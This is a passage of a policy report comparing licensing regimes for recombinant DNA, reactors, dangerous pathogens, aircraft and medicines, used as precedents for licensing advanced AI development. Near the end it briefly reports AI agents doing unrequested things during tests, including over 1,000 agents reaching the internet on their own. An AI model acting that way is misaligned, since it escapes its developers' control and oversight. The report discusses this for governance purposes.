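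Biological containment weakens the microbe so that it will die if it escapes. The Guidelines allowed a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* for the least risky work. For riskier work, they required a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre might leave 10,000 survivors even if the strain met this standard. The strictest category required an equally weak strain, with the weakness confirmed by tests in animals.

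Scientists could trade one kind of containment for the other. To clone random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, they could use the strictest biological category in a P3 laboratory or the second strictest in a P4 laboratory.

The Guidelines prohibited scientists from cloning genes for potent toxins or DNA from the most dangerous germs, deliberately releasing a modified organism, or spreading drug resistance to germs that did not acquire it naturally if this might make a disease harder to treat. Scientists also needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of a modified microbe.

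The rules hindered some of the teams racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a team in San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then had to destroy the results and repeat the work. The next year a Harvard team flew to a military research site in England because it needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene. A rival group working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated much more leniently, and succeeded first. Both groups wanted bacteria that made the same harmless protein, but the required containment depended on the source of the DNA.

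### Cambridge and Congress

In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held public hearings and halted work at the two highest containment levels for several months. It also appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists, who heard evidence from both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February. Unlike the Guidelines, the law applied to everyone in the city, including companies that received no federal money.

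Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to regulate recombinant DNA research nationally. The main ones would have extended the Guidelines to private companies and enforced them through laboratory licences, inspections and penalties. They differed over who should run the system and whether a city like Cambridge could set stricter rules. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and new evidence suggested that it would be very difficult to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the strictest of the leading bills, withdrew his support for it that autumn. Neither chamber passed a bill, so the Guidelines remained a set of conditions for receiving grants.

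### How the rules loosened

The people who wrote the original rules had expected to relax them as evidence accumulated, and NIH soon did. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted some kinds. A year later, NIH allowed most work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* at the lowest containment level. In 1982 it replaced the outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. In 1987 the National Research Council concluded that engineered organisms posed no unique risks, and advised regulators to consider an organism's traits and surroundings instead of the technique that had produced it.

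For decades, NIH continued to use a national advisory committee to review experiments that put modified genes into people. In 2018 it proposed ending this review, and the next year it did so, leaving the job to local committees and the FDA. According to the National Academies, a 2013 revision had expanded the Guidelines to cover synthetic DNA, which scientists could by then order from commercial suppliers.

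### One experiment under the current Guidelines

Suppose a university scientist wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to dengue virus to track the infection in mice. The current NIH Guidelines (2024) sort germs into four risk groups. Group 1 germs do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 4 germs are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat. Dengue is in group 2, for germs whose diseases are rarely serious and often treatable.

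The scientist starts with the risk group but must also consider how the virus spreads, how much of it the experiment will use and what the new gene might do. A modification that helped the virus infect new hosts, for example, would be a reason to raise the containment level. The Guidelines call this assessment "ultimately a subjective process".

There are still four physical containment levels, now called biosafety levels (BL) 1 to 4. Work with group 2 germs usually takes place at BL2, and the scientist could grow dengue virus in cell cultures at that level. But the Guidelines recommend a higher level for experiments that infect animals with the virus, so the scientist would probably propose BL3 for the work with mice.

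The proposal then goes to the university's biosafety committee, which must have at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. The proposal must state where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequence is, which host and carrier the scientist will use, what protein the gene will make and how the laboratory will contain the virus. Until the committee approves, the scientist may design the gene and even order it, but cannot put it into the virus, which the Guidelines define as the start of the research. After approval, the experiment can start without anyone at NIH having seen the proposal.

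Other experiments follow different routes:

| Experiment | Who must agree before it starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally, where this could make disease harder to control | The NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the local committee |
| Cloning a gene for one of the deadliest toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the local committee |
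| Putting modified genes into people | The local committee and any other regulator with authority |
| Modifying a germ in risk groups 2 to 4 | The local committee |
| Some lower-risk work, such as making DNA that contains no more than two-thirds of an animal virus's genome | Nobody, but the scientist must notify the local committee at the start |
| Exempt experiments | Nobody |

The toxin rule applies if less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 7 millionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram person, would kill half of the animals in a test. NIH must also approve any containment level lower than the one the Guidelines specify, and it sets the conditions for work with a few especially restricted germs.

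Most decisions therefore rest with a committee at the institution that wants to do the research. A boiler inspector works for an insurer or a state, but most members of a biosafety committee are colleagues of the applicant. They know the laboratory and can decide quickly, but they may find it awkward to refuse a prominent scientist who brings in large grants. Outside checks on the committees have increased. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to publish the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025. Institutions must also report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if someone is exposed to a modified organism in a BL2 laboratory or may have been exposed in a BL3 or BL4 laboratory.

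### Whom the Guidelines miss

NIH can enforce the Guidelines because it funds research. An institution that violates them may lose its grants, or may have to get NIH's approval for every recombinant DNA project. If a university receives any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, all its recombinant DNA projects must comply, including those NIH doesn't fund.

The system does not cover companies that take no such money, or amateurs working at home. Grace reports that industry followed the Guidelines voluntarily. A few places, such as Cambridge, have their own laws. The Federal Select Agent Program does cover companies and amateurs, but only for the germs and toxins on its list. No general American law requires permission to make a recombinant organism.

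The Guidelines also cover only modified organisms, so they don't require a scientist to get a committee's approval to study a natural germ, even one as deadly as any modified one. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that would fill this gap. It would cover laboratory research on natural disease-causing germs, modified organisms other than plants, and toxins, wherever the research might endanger human health. NIH planned to publish a final version in autumn 2026 but had not done so by early December.

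The draft would loosen some controls and tighten others, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). One committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee, and committees could lower the containment for germs in risk group 2 without asking NIH. But every institution would have to publish its accident reports and get NIH to approve a written assurance of its biosafety arrangements, valid for four years. The assurance would resemble a licence for the organisation, but it would still be only a condition of funding. The largest gap would therefore remain, because institutions that receive no NIH money would not have to comply. NIH asked the public how it might encourage them to do so voluntarily. Federal policy on the highest-risk work became stricter in July 2026, when NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced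 a new government-wide policy that bans some kinds of research outright.

### Licences required by law

Australia regulates the same research through a statute that applies to everyone. The Gene Technology Act (Australian Government, 2000) made it an offence to "deal with" a genetically modified organism without a licence, with exceptions for safer work. The definition of dealing is very broad, and the version in the University of New England's *Determining a 'Dealing' in relation to GMO research* includes conducting experiments as well as making, breeding, growing, transporting and even possessing the organism. An Australian scientist may therefore need official approval long before there is a product to sell.

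Australian law reserves its full procedure for the riskier dealings. Exempt dealings need no approval from the national regulator. The next class, "notifiable low risk dealings", must be assessed by a biosafety committee. The committee at UNSW, a university in Sydney, meets monthly. The *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* assign each kind of low-risk dealing to a containment level, as the NIH Guidelines do.

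Everything else needs a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator. In the laboratory, this includes making a virus more virulent than its parent strain and breeding a modified animal that gives off infectious agents. For laboratory work, UNSW's *Containment Facilities Requirements* puts the regulator's assessment at 90 working days and the whole process at up to six months. A licence to release an organism into the environment can take up to two years.

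Dealing without a licence can lead to two years in prison, or five if the offence causes or is likely to cause significant harm to people or the environment. The maximum fine for an individual in the more serious case is 2,000 penalty units, or A$660,000 at the 2025 rate. A lesser offence does not require proof of intent. A draft amendment from the Australian Department of Health would add civil penalties, which are easier for a regulator to impose than criminal ones.

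The European Union and Britain call work with modified organisms behind barriers "contained use". A 2009 EU directive covers micro-organisms and divides the work into four classes. Britain's 2014 regulations follow the same scheme and also cover modified plants and animals.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do | Longest normal wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority the first time it uses the premises | None under the EU directive |
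| 2 | Low | Notify the authority of the work | 45 days in new premises; none if the premises have already qualified |
| 3 | Moderate | Get written consent | 45 days in premises that have already qualified, otherwise 90 |
| 4 | High | Get written consent | The same as for class 3 |

Class 2 work in a new laboratory falls between registration and licensing. The work may begin after 45 days unless the authority objects, so a slow official cannot block a low-risk project. In classes 3 and 4, work cannot start until the authority replies. Member states set their own penalties. In Britain, a breach can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

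These laws cover the companies and private laboratories that the American system misses, and they can penalize offenders who do not receive grants. They still rely on scientists and local committees to judge most experiments, so statutory systems differ from the American one more in whom they cover and how they punish violations than in daily laboratory work. Regulators decide fairly quickly, partly because they review only a minority of projects.

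### Did the rules work, or was the hazard small?

In 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that scientists had carried out countless recombinant DNA experiments without a reported incident, and that as far as anyone knew, none had endangered public health. This could mean that the rules prevented accidents or that the experiments carried little risk to begin with.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, at least for ordinary experiments. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears directly by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that mice which swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. The rules were then relaxed, and scientists did far more experiments with far fewer precautions. If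 strict containment had been preventing disasters, accidents should have become more common, but they did not.

That last argument has limits. NIH relaxed the rules first for the experiments that looked safest, and work with dangerous germs still needs strong containment. A few mild infections among laboratory workers might also have gone unnoticed. But in 1974 people feared epidemics and cancers among the public, which would have been much harder to miss.

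Grace concludes that the dangers the scientists at Asilomar wanted to avert were probably close to non-existent. The scientists may still have been right to act, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause of several months. Experts still disagree about whether they should have known better in 1975. Many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes safely, and the Guidelines made them learn, which was useful whether or not the original fear was justified. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count this among Asilomar's most important results.

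It is harder to say whether the rules would have coped with a serious hazard. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from a laboratory once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if one escape would be enough to destroy civilisation, they delay its destruction by only about a month. At the original rate, there would be about 120 escapes in ten years. To get the chance of even one escape in that time below 1%, the precautions would have to cut the rate about 12,000-fold.

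Several barriers together could in principle achieve this. If two independent barriers each fail once in a hundred times, both fail only once in ten thousand. But real barriers may share a weakness, such as a badly trained worker, and scientists can misjudge how strong the barriers are. The weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s turned out to be hardier than its designers had believed. Recombinant DNA research never tested containment against a microbe that was both very dangerous and able to spread, so its good safety record is weak evidence that containment would have worked against one.

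### Who defined the problem

The best-known criticism of Asilomar is about who took part. In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science Hurlbut (2025) sees Asilomar's main legacy as a model of scientific self-regulation that may have protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually bred distrust. Molecular biologists chose both the questions and the answers, treating the issue as one of laboratory safety and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. According to Blue and Hogan, Hurlbut argued in earlier work that this gets democracy wrong, because the public should help decide what a technology is for, not just hear from experts whether it is safe. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that even the discussion of hazards centred on experiments the participants wanted to do.

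Berg thought the meeting succeeded because its narrow agenda kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. A four-day meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of human engineering might have ended with no safety rules at all. Berg also believed that scientists had earned public trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Because the rules were not in a statute, NIH could relax them quickly once the danger looked smaller.

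Both sides can cite Cambridge's experience. Its residents studied the subject for months, then let the research continue, so public involvement did not lead to the ban many scientists had feared. But the residents largely accepted the scientists' technical rules, which suggests those rules were reasonable even though outsiders had little part in writing them. Neither point answers Hurlbut's wider objection, because the Cambridge board judged whether the laboratories were safe after scientists had already set the direction of the research.

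Some of the original organisers later accepted part of the criticism. Many of them attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Commercial interests had grown, and public views had become too polarised for a group of scientists to settle the matter among themselves.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 had a wider agenda and did not try to produce a single set of rules. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, participants spent the next three months drafting 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of at least 10% of attendees. One condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 meeting had excluded from discussion. Another dealt with organisms released on purpose, such as the engineered bacteria that farmers now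 spread on millions of American acres to supply crops with nitrogen. Laboratory containment does not help with such releases, and one working group discussed a separate set of safety levels for open environments.

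## Permission before completion in nuclear power, pathogen research, aviation and medicine

Proposals to license AI development also borrow from the rules for reactors, dangerous pathogens, aircraft and medicines. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use three American agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the FDA, to illustrate how a government might control the training and release of models. All three agencies let anyone draw up a design, but they differ in how far a developer may go before asking for permission and in how much the developer must prove by then.

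### Reactors

An American company can design a reactor and order many of its parts without a licence. It needs a construction permit before it builds the structures that matter for safety and, under the traditional procedure, a separate operating licence before it loads the fuel. The construction permit comes years before there is any risk of a nuclear accident, because a plant without fuel cannot have one. But once the plant is built, nobody can move it away from an earthquake fault, and its foundations are hard to inspect.

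The application for a construction permit describes the site, the main features of the design and how the plant would behave in an accident. It may leave some technical questions open. NRC engineers review it, and an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion. For the operating licence, the company submits the final design and its plans for testing, staffing and emergencies. NRC inspectors visit during construction and work full-time at operating plants. The agency can shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

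Separating the construction permit from the operating licence makes it harder to refuse the licence. In 1956 the advisory committee reported that nobody knew enough to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely there. The NRC's predecessor issued a construction permit anyway, expecting to resolve the doubts before the plant opened. Trade unions sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, warned that the momentum would be with the applicant once it had spent millions. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, though nobody was hurt.

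The second decision can also ruin an owner. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, but local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. By the time the NRC granted a full licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close it. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never supplied power commercially.

The NRC created a one-step alternative, Part 52, in 1989. Under it, a company can get a combined licence to build and operate a plant, then show that the finished plant matches what the NRC approved. By 2024 two reactors had come into service this way, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 52 and the older route, Part 50, mostly suit large water-cooled reactors.

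A third route, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). It is open to any type of reactor and relies more on analysis of each design's risks, so developers of unusual designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors (NRC, 2026). An official cited in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) expects the agency to approve designs within 18 months and says application costs could fall by half or more.

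Part 53 is one piece of a larger effort to speed up licensing. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that an executive order required the NRC to overhaul its rules by 23 November 2026. Formal hearings on objections to a licence used to take years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and most should finish in about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC has also decided to concentrate the advisory committee's work on new designs and significant safety issues.

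Recent reviews have been fairly quick. The review of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee took 14 months, according to NRC (2026). In November the agency approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical works in Texas, keeping to an 18-month schedule. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) adds that Dow, the owner, will need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel, and has not yet decided whether to build. It is too early to tell whether faster reviews will lead to cheaper plants or to missed faults.

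### What licensing adds to the cost of a reactor

The cost of building American reactors rose steeply from the late 1960s, while regulators were adding requirements. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs in South Korea fell over the long run. Since South Korea also requires permission to build and to operate, licensing alone cannot explain the American increase. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison left out interest payments, which are the main cost of delay, and that nobody had audited the South Korean figures.

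Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But soft costs are hard to separate from the costs of regulation, because some supervisors were there to document compliance.

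At the Vogtle nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about four years to review the application, and construction took more than eleven. After the licence was granted, steel bars in a foundation did not match the approved design, and work had to wait for a licence amendment. A rule that fixes a design in advance can therefore delay construction even if the review is quick, because builders keep finding reasons to change the design.

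The benefit is harder to measure. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, caused no deaths that investigators could detect. But that plant had passed every licensing stage, and nobody knows how many accidents an unlicensed industry would have had. Cancelling reactors also led to deaths where utilities burned more coal instead.

### Dangerous germs and toxins

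The Federal Select Agent Program requires permission earlier than the nuclear rules do, before a laboratory can possess certain germs and toxins. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the government to keep a list of them, which includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox and the poison ricin (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Congress first regulated transfers of these agents in 1996, then extended the rules to possession and use after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001.

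*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines what AI regulators might learn from the US Federal Select Agent Program. The law calls the program's permission "registration", but it is really a licence, because a laboratory cannot start work until it receives a certificate. The certificate covers only the agents it names. To get one, a laboratory must appoint an official responsible for compliance, write security and safety plans, and pass an inspection. The FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to the agents.

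Federal inspectors return at least every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and visit at least once in between, often unannounced. They examine the building and its records and interview staff. If they find serious violations, the program can suspend or revoke the registration, and the laboratory must stop using the agents immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties.

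A registered laboratory still needs separate approval for a few experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to drugs or combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in ways that might make them more dangerous. Between 2014 and 2021 the program received 113 requests about experiments that might need this approval. Of these, 20 did, and the program refused 8 because they could have made human disease harder to control. Those 20 requests came from 9 of the 276 registered organisations. A narrow rule can stop particular projects without making every scientist wait for a decision.

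Anderson-Samways and Acharya judge that the program has probably made research safer. It suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, and three former officials told them that the registration process worked. This is modest evidence. The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations, but not how many infections or thefts they prevented, and the officials had all worked with the program.

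There is also little evidence on how much the rules burden research. One of the officials, who by then worked at a laboratory the program inspects, said a colleague expected to wait a year for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than a fifth of researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back science.

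The study's main criticism is that inspectors work from checklists. Checklists are clear and can catch steps that even an expert would forget, but laboratories may learn to prepare for the checklist rather than for the danger. The program's list of agents also includes only threats that have already been recognised, so a scientist could make an unlisted virus far more dangerous without having to register. Another gap came to light in a 2015 scandal, when an army laboratory in Utah was found to have been sending out live anthrax for years in the belief that it had been killed. The rules did not classify dead anthrax as a select agent.

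Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which lists dangerous germs but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for work with those not on the list. They concede that such assessments are difficult when experts disagree about the danger. They think both countries' rules are a good precedent for requiring a licence during AI development, as long as the requirement covers only high-risk work. They would combine checklists with case-by-case judgement, and slow or pause development if nobody could estimate the risk well enough.

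They also acknowledge that some of their recommendations come from general arguments about regulation, not from evidence about the program. The precedent best supports the legal point that the United States already requires permission for research that could harm outsiders. It is less useful as a practical guide, because an inspector can identify anthrax with a laboratory test but has no equally simple way to identify a dangerous AI model.

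### Aircraft

A manufacturer can build a prototype aircraft and run its engines on the ground without the FAA's permission. The aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies, because in flight it can fall on people who have nothing to do with it. The application describes the aircraft, the purpose of the tests, and where and for how long it will fly. An inspector examines the aircraft and sets limits on its use. Test flights usually have to stay over open water or thinly populated land, and the aircraft may not carry paying passengers.

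The FAA requires much less evidence before test flights than it does later, because the manufacturer needs those flights to produce the later evidence. Restrictions on where the aircraft can fly compensate for the uncertainty about it, much like containment in a laboratory, although the test pilot still bears the risk.

To sell the aircraft for ordinary use, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design. Early in the process, the company and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The evidence includes calculations, ground tests and flights, some with FAA pilots. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. This margin is much smaller than the 3.5 for an ordinary pressure vessel because extra metal would make the aircraft too heavy. The calculations and tests therefore have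 to be more thorough. The factory then needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. The FAA can ground a whole fleet if it later finds a fault.

The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years. Much of that time goes to engineering the company would have to do anyway, so the figure overstates the delay that regulation causes.

Some evidence on the benefit of type certification comes from amateur-built aircraft, which can keep flying under experimental certificates without it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2012 that they made up nearly 10% of the country's private and business fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. That is what one would expect if type certification saves lives, but many of the pilots were also new to an aircraft that they or another amateur had built.

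The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent failure of aircraft certification. Boeing developed the plane as a variant of a 1960s airliner, and the FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the nose down, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. A regulator that depends on the developer's experts can miss a late change, particularly when the developer presents the product as a modest update.

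### Medicines

American drug companies can invent a molecule and test it on animals without FDA approval. Before giving an unapproved drug to people, a company normally has to file an investigational new drug application, which contains the results of the animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial can begin after 30 days if the FDA does not object and an ethics committee has approved it. European rules for low-risk genetic work in new laboratories similarly allow the work to begin if the regulator does not object by a deadline.

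| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–80 | To find a safe dose and learn what the drug does in the body |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | To see whether it seems to work in patients |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | To confirm the benefit and find less common side effects |

Before each later trial of the drug, the company sends the FDA the new plan and gets the ethics committee's approval, but it does not need to wait another 30 days. The FDA can still impose a "clinical hold" at any time, which prevents a trial from starting or stops the company from giving the drug to more people. Lapteva and Pariser found in 2016 that the agency had put about 9% of one year's new applications on hold. FDA inspectors can also visit trial sites and check their records. To sell the drug, the company must file a much larger application and wait for the FDA to approve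 it.

Congress tightened control over drug trials because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market in 1960 and 1961, but the law barely controlled what happened before a drug went on sale. The company that wanted to sell thalidomide gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors, supposedly for research. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, and at least 17 babies were born with defects.

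A first drug trial can injure people even when a regulator has approved it, so researchers expose people gradually to limit the harm from poor predictions. In 2006 a British regulator approved a test of an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six volunteers who received it suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. Only six people had taken the drug, and fewer would have been harmed if the doctors had waited to see how the first volunteer reacted. Regulators afterwards advised leaving time between dosing the first few volunteers.

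### Peltzman and the cost of drug regulation

The 1962 law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. A statistical model based on the size of the drug market predicted no such fall, so Peltzman attributed it to the law. Doctors' continued prescribing of the earlier drugs suggested that few had been useless. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a tax of 5–10% on their medicines.

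Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to have harmed innovation, though less than Peltzman had estimated.

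Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefit. The FDA had outside experts review the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, which undermines the assumption that the market would quickly eliminate ineffective drugs.

Delay also harms patients. Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that any extra harm from unsafe drugs had amounted to at most 56,000 years lost. This suggests that a regulator with more staff can reduce delay without giving up its power to refuse approval. None of these studies isolates the effect of the 30-day wait before the first trial, which is probably a small part of the total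 harm from delay.

### Objects a regulator can control

Reactors, germs, aircraft and pills are all physical things that an inspector can find. Vermeer (2024) considers how much this matters in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report comparing AI that generates text and other content with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption (scrambling information to keep it secret) and genetic engineering. Vermeer asks whether each technology is dangerous, has both civilian and military uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and depends on physical things that a government can control.

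Nuclear technology meets all four conditions. Encryption, by contrast, is cheap to develop and spreads as software. The American government tried for decades to restrict exports of its strongest forms, but determined foreign users got them anyway, and there is some evidence that American companies lost sales. Some products included encryption deliberately weakened for export, which left security flaws that experts were still finding in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns against relying on control of software or model weights. But the rules restricted exporting the software, not writing it, so they are better evidence about stopping a finished model from spreading than about licensing a training run.

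Vermeer thinks the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear system might suit it, though Vermeer mainly means the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, not the licensing of power stations. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous and cheap to make, strict controls might fail, and shared norms like those in genetic research might work better.

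Vermeer also thinks that controls need broad agreement about the danger, which biologists had at Asilomar in 1975 and AI researchers lacked in 2024. Agreement helped at Asilomar, but it may matter less when the state can enforce a rule, as Congress did when it regulated steamboat boilers despite many owners' objections.

The table compares these four American regimes with the country's rules for pressure vessels and recombinant DNA. The rules for reactors and pressure vessels require permission long before the equipment holds anything dangerous. The other regimes usually require permission just before the first step that could hurt someone.

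| Regime | What the permission covers | When the developer needs it | What the developer can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | One plant at one site | Before building the main safety structures, and before loading fuel | Design the reactor and order many parts |
| Select agents | An organisation, its approved staff and the agents named on its certificate | Before possessing the agent, and again before a few restricted experiments | Plan the research and work with unlisted germs, subject to any other rules |
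| Aircraft | One prototype, then the design | Before the first flight, and before ordinary commercial use | Design and build the prototype and test it on the ground |
| Medicines | Human trials of one drug, then its sale | Before the first human dose, and before sale | Invent the drug and test it on animals |
| Pressure vessels | The manufacturer, then each finished vessel | Before making vessels that will carry the ASME stamp, and before installation | Design the vessel |
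| Recombinant DNA | One research project, at institutions that receive NIH money for such work | Usually before making the modified organism | Design the gene and order it |

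## The case for requiring a licence to develop advanced AI

American rules for medicines and aircraft require permission shortly before the first step that could hurt people. Supporters of development licences think training is that step for the most capable AI models. Some would have a regulator judge every large training run. Others, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced development until the government had written rules for it, and would never permit the most powerful systems.

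### Why release may be too late

Someone could steal or leak a model once it has been trained, even before the developer deploys it. Anderljung and colleagues list this risk first among their reasons for licensing development as well as deployment. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse a stolen model than to build one.

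A leak of a model's weights would also be permanent, because nobody can recall copied files the way the FAA can ground a fleet of aircraft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A Stanford team then used LLaMA to build a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. The team soon took the imitation offline, partly over safety concerns, but the instructions for reproducing it stayed online. The episode is good evidence that weights spread quickly. Because Meta had chosen to share LLaMA, though, it is only weak evidence that thieves can take weights from a developer that guards them.

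A model can also do harm while only its developer has it. Staff may rely on it for important work, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own) may do things during a test that nobody asked for. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites several such incidents from 2026, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own.

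Developers may not know in advance which models need guarding. Anderljung and colleagues explain that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but that particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Fewer dispute that a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test. A developer might therefore learn that a model was dangerous only after someone had stolen or copied it.

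Supporters add that companies should not judge their own safety. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling its models if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises, but each company decides for itself when its promise applies.

The full argument for a development licence depends on six claims:

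1. An advanced model can cause severe harm after training begins and before its developer releases it.
2. Nobody can undo some of that harm, especially once copies of a dangerous model have spread.
3. Existing laws, company promises and checks at release would not prevent enough of it.
4. Before training starts, a regulator can tell which plans are safe enough, or can at least demand precautions that will work.
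5. The regulator can find the developers that need a licence and stop those that do not have one.
6. The harm that licences prevent matters more than the benefits they delay.

If developers cannot foresee what an AI model will be able to do, officials have a reason to get involved early. But officials cannot foresee it either, so they may have no good grounds for granting or refusing a licence. One answer is to require precautions that should work whatever the model turns out to be like, such as strong security and a reliable way to switch it off. NIH's containment levels and the large design margin in the French boiler rules worked in a similar way.

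### A licence for careful organisations

The 2023 white paper has the simplest design. Developers would have to apply for a licence for models that might have severely dangerous abilities, with training compute as a rough first test of which models are covered. A government could refuse a licence unless the developer showed that it could protect its models from theft, kept a register of risks and safety incidents, and assessed the risks before each new training run.

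These requirements mostly concern the organisation, not the model. An inspector can check a company's security before training starts, much as ASME's reviewers check a factory before it makes pressure vessels. This makes applications easier to decide, but a company with excellent security could still train a model that nobody can control. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest stricter standards for the model itself. One is to avoid large jumps in ability between generations of models, so that experience with the last model remains a useful guide. They describe such practices as undeveloped.

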